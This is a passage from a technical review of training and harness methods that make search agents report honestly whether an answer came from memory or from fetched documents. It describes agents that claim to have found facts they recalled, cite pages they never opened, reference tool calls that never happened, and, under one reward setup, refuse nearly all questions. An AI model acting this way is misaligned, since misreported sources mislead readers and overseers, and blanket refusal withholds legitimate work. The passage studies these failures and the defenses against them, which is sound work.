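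This kind of reward needs a known collection of documents and a correct passage for each training question, and SSRL has neither. RING also doesn't fully separate memory from evidence, because it puts recalled passages between tags labelled "retrieval" even though they come from the model itself. Its developers warn that the model may paraphrase or distort what it memorised, which makes sources harder to trace, and they suggest outside verification where citations must be exact. A program could use the titles to look up each recalled passage in the original collection, which would make verification easier, but someone would have to keep the collection available.

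### Rewards for admitting that nothing was found

SSRL gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give it a score of its own. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and a refusal earns an amount that depends on the question:

refusal reward = 1 − p^γ

Here, p is the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent got right, with a minimum of 0.05. The exponent γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and lowering it reduces the reward for refusing. The best results came with γ at 0.2. At that setting, an agent with a 5 percent chance of being right earns about 0.45 for refusing, much more than the 0.05 it can expect from answering. If its chance is 90 percent, refusing earns only about 0.02. Refusing and answering have the same expected reward when the chance is roughly 25 percent.

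The training also lowers the refusal reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

This adjustment matters because a fixed refusal reward can lead a model to refuse almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model without first showing it examples of successful searches, a fixed refusal reward of just 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9 percent of questions. GRPO probably contributes to this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it calculates advantages. If 15 of 16 attempts give wrong answers and one refuses, the refusal gets an advantage of almost +4, however small its reward.

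The results were much better with the adjustable reward and after practice on example searches. The table shows averages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three sets of questions that require several facts.

| Training | Correct, of all questions (%) | Refused (%) | Correct, of questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Adjustable refusal reward | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |

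For every 100 questions, the agent gave about 28 wrong answers instead of 44, and about two fewer correct ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by 10.3 percentage points.

A refusal reward discourages wrong guesses, but not correct answers attributed to the wrong source. Search-R1 would still receive the full outcome reward after claiming to have "found out" who Laertes's father was. A model with a better memory can answer correctly after more failed searches, and this reward doesn't encourage it to report that the answer came from memory. A stricter version could give full credit only if the retrieved text supports the answer or the model states that it is relying on memory.

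### Rewards for using the fetched text

Another approach is to reward a model for basing its reasoning on what it fetched. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks whether each query in a search agent's transcript follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search follows from the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning.

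The weakest step was usually using the search results in the reasoning that followed. For the main version of Search-R1 tested, a language model judged that 56.4 percent of the reasoning blocks after a search used the results properly on HotpotQA, and 68.5 percent did on Natural Questions. A "Format" variant of Search-R1 scored only 24.1 percent on Natural Questions, although the two versions answered almost the same share of questions correctly (48.0 and 48.8 percent).

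Zhou and colleagues then added the three checks to the reward in a method called VERITAS. The trained agent did around 14 percent better than a similar Search-R1 model on the step from results to reasoning, and around 7.7 percent better on the step from reasoning to answer. Its answers were also slightly more accurate.

The judge compares the reasoning with the information block, regardless of the block's source. If a self-search model generated a false birth date in the block and then reasoned carefully from it, the reasoning would pass. The reward therefore makes sense only when the block contains real documents. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether the model took the information from a document or recalled it.

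In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this. They delete the retrieved text from a finished transcript, keep the model's reasoning, and have the model answer again. If the answer changes, the original answer depended on the text. They also test whether the model can answer the question without searching.

Running these tests on every attempt would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal activations. The predictions are numbers between 0 and 1, called reliance and sufficiency below. A correct answer earns:

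- After a search: 1 + λ × reliance × (1 − sufficiency) − a cost for repeated searches
- Without a search: 1 + α × sufficiency

The constants λ and α set the size of the bonuses. The model gains most from searching when it doesn't know the answer and relies on what it finds. When it knows the answer, it gains more by answering directly. This encourages the model to keep recalled and retrieved information apart, because it has less reason to search just to add support to an answer it already remembers.

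The classifiers need regular retraining as the model changes. Late in training, the original classifiers' AUC for predicting reliance in the smaller model fell to 0.589, not far above guessing, while retrained classifiers scored 0.878.

On Natural Questions, a 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 model answered 45.3 percent of questions correctly with 2.1 searches each, while Search-R1 answered 35.2 percent correctly with 3.3 searches each. Cheng and colleagues then took questions that each agent had searched for and answered correctly, and replaced the fact containing the answer in the retrieved text. Search-R1 kept its original answer 4.9 percent of the time and Search-G1 3.4 percent, so both agents usually followed the altered text. But a model this small can recall few of the answers, as the untrained version got only 14.2 percent right from memory. A model that recalls more might keep its original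 answer more often.

Deleting the text is an imperfect test. An answer can stay the same because the model had already copied the fact into its reasoning, although removing the reasoning as well rarely changed the result. An answer can also change just because a transcript with missing results is unusual input for the model.

Neither method covers citations, because the agents give short answers without references. Zhang and colleagues include citations in the same training as their refusal reward. Each retrieved document has an identifier, such as "2-1" for the first result of the second search, and the agent lists the identifiers that support its answer. A language model then judges whether the cited documents contain all the facts needed and whether any are irrelevant. The three scores combine as follows:

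advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × citation coverage − 1 × irrelevant citations

The training puts each score on a common scale within the group of attempts, then adds the scores together. As a result, good citations count for more than a right answer or a well-judged refusal. The reward encourages citations that support the answer, which helps readers, but it can't rule out post-rationalization.

### Training models to name the source of a memory

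A recalled fact usually comes without a source because ordinary training doesn't link facts to the documents they came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every training document an identifier and trains the model to answer a question with both a response and the identifier of a document that supports it. The test questions came from documents whose identifiers the model had seen in pretraining but not when it was later trained to cite.

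That work used a synthetic collection of biographies in which each citation covered a single fact. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, with titles as identifiers. Simply adding a title to the end of each document helped the model cite passages it had memorised, but it often failed to cite the right document when a fact was worded differently.

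They generated extra training questions, some asking the model to state facts from a document given its title, and others asking it to answer a question and name the documents that support the answer. With 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, this raised citation precision, the share of citations that are correct, by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with adding titles alone. Precision was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original collection. The larger GPT-4.1 gave better answers than these models but less reliable citations, so knowing a fact and knowing where it appears seem to be partly separate skills.

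Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models without retrieval invented as many as 91.4 percent of their references. To prevent this, they let the model pick only tokens that continue a title in the collection when it writes a citation. The model therefore can't invent a title, though it can still choose the wrong one.

These results show that a model can recall a fact together with a source. Such a citation gives a place to find the fact, but the model has not fetched the source, and a reader could easily assume that it has just checked it. An interface could avoid this by labelling the citation "from memory", or the harness could fetch and check the document before showing the answer. Huang and colleagues found that remembered citations worked better when retrieval was poor, retrieved citations worked better when it was good, and combining the two worked best overall.

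### Rules in the harness

A harness can prevent some errors that training only makes less likely. The most basic rule is that only the harness may write an information block. The harness can enforce this by stopping the model after each query and removing any information tags the model writes itself. The R1-Searcher++ prompt includes instructions for the same behaviour, but a model can fail to follow them.

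A second rule is that every citation must point to an entry in the fetch log. The model can cite documents by identifier, as in the work by Zhang and colleagues, and the harness can replace each identifier with the real web address and reject any identifier that isn't in the log. The harness could also use the technique from *Cite Pretrain* to limit the model to the identifiers of documents it has fetched. The model then couldn't formally cite a page it hadn't fetched, although it could still write "according to the city archive" in an ordinary sentence.

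Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, extends this idea to everything an agent says about its tools. After each tool call, the harness creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts from the output, and short codes, called hashes, computed from the input and output. It then signs the receipt:

signature = HMAC(receipt number, tool name, input hash, output hash, time; secret key)

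HMAC is a standard method for computing a code, used here as a signature, from a message and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid signature for a search that didn't happen. In Basu's printed formula, the signature doesn't directly cover the number of results or the key facts. To detect changes to those, the harness would have to check them against the original output.

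The model then labels each claim in its answer by its kind of support, such as direct tool output, inference, an outside source or no evidence, and gives the receipt number. A program compares the claims with the receipts. Basu adapted the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people can come to know things.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial agent responses, two thirds of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened and 78.4 percent of citations to sources the agent never fetched, and it wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct responses. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The system also depends on the model adding the required labels, which appeared in 85 to 92 percent of responses.

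The figure for sources is lower because some agents run their own web searches, for which the harness has no receipts. In those cases, Basu's system fetches each cited page and checks whether it exists and matches the claim. This catches invented addresses, but it can't detect when an agent cites a real, supporting page that it never opened.

Even a complete log and valid receipts prove only that the agent received a page, not that a claim came from it. The table shows what different checks would find if an agent remembered that a bridge opened in 1932 and cited a city archive page for the date.

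| What happened | Is the page in the fetch log? | Does the page give 1932? | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the page | No | Perhaps | Checking the log |
| The agent opened the page, but it gives no date | Yes | No | Comparing the claim with the page |
| The agent opened the page but took the date from memory | Yes | Yes | Deleting or changing the date on the page and running the agent again |

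A rule about citations prevents the first error but not the other two. It might make the second more common, because an agent that must cite something from its log may attach a remembered fact to the most closely related page there.

To catch the second error, the harness has to compare each claim with the text of the page, and simple comparisons work poorly. Gurram tested a monitor that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. In a comparison run without the monitor, only 24 percent of those tasks had wrong answers, while the error rate across all tasks was 56 percent. The rule was therefore worse than withholding answers at random, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as unsupported figures. A language model can make finer comparisons, but it costs more and also makes mistakes.

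The third error harms the reader least, because the page supports the claim. But it is also the hardest to prevent, because it cannot be detected from either the report or the fetch log.
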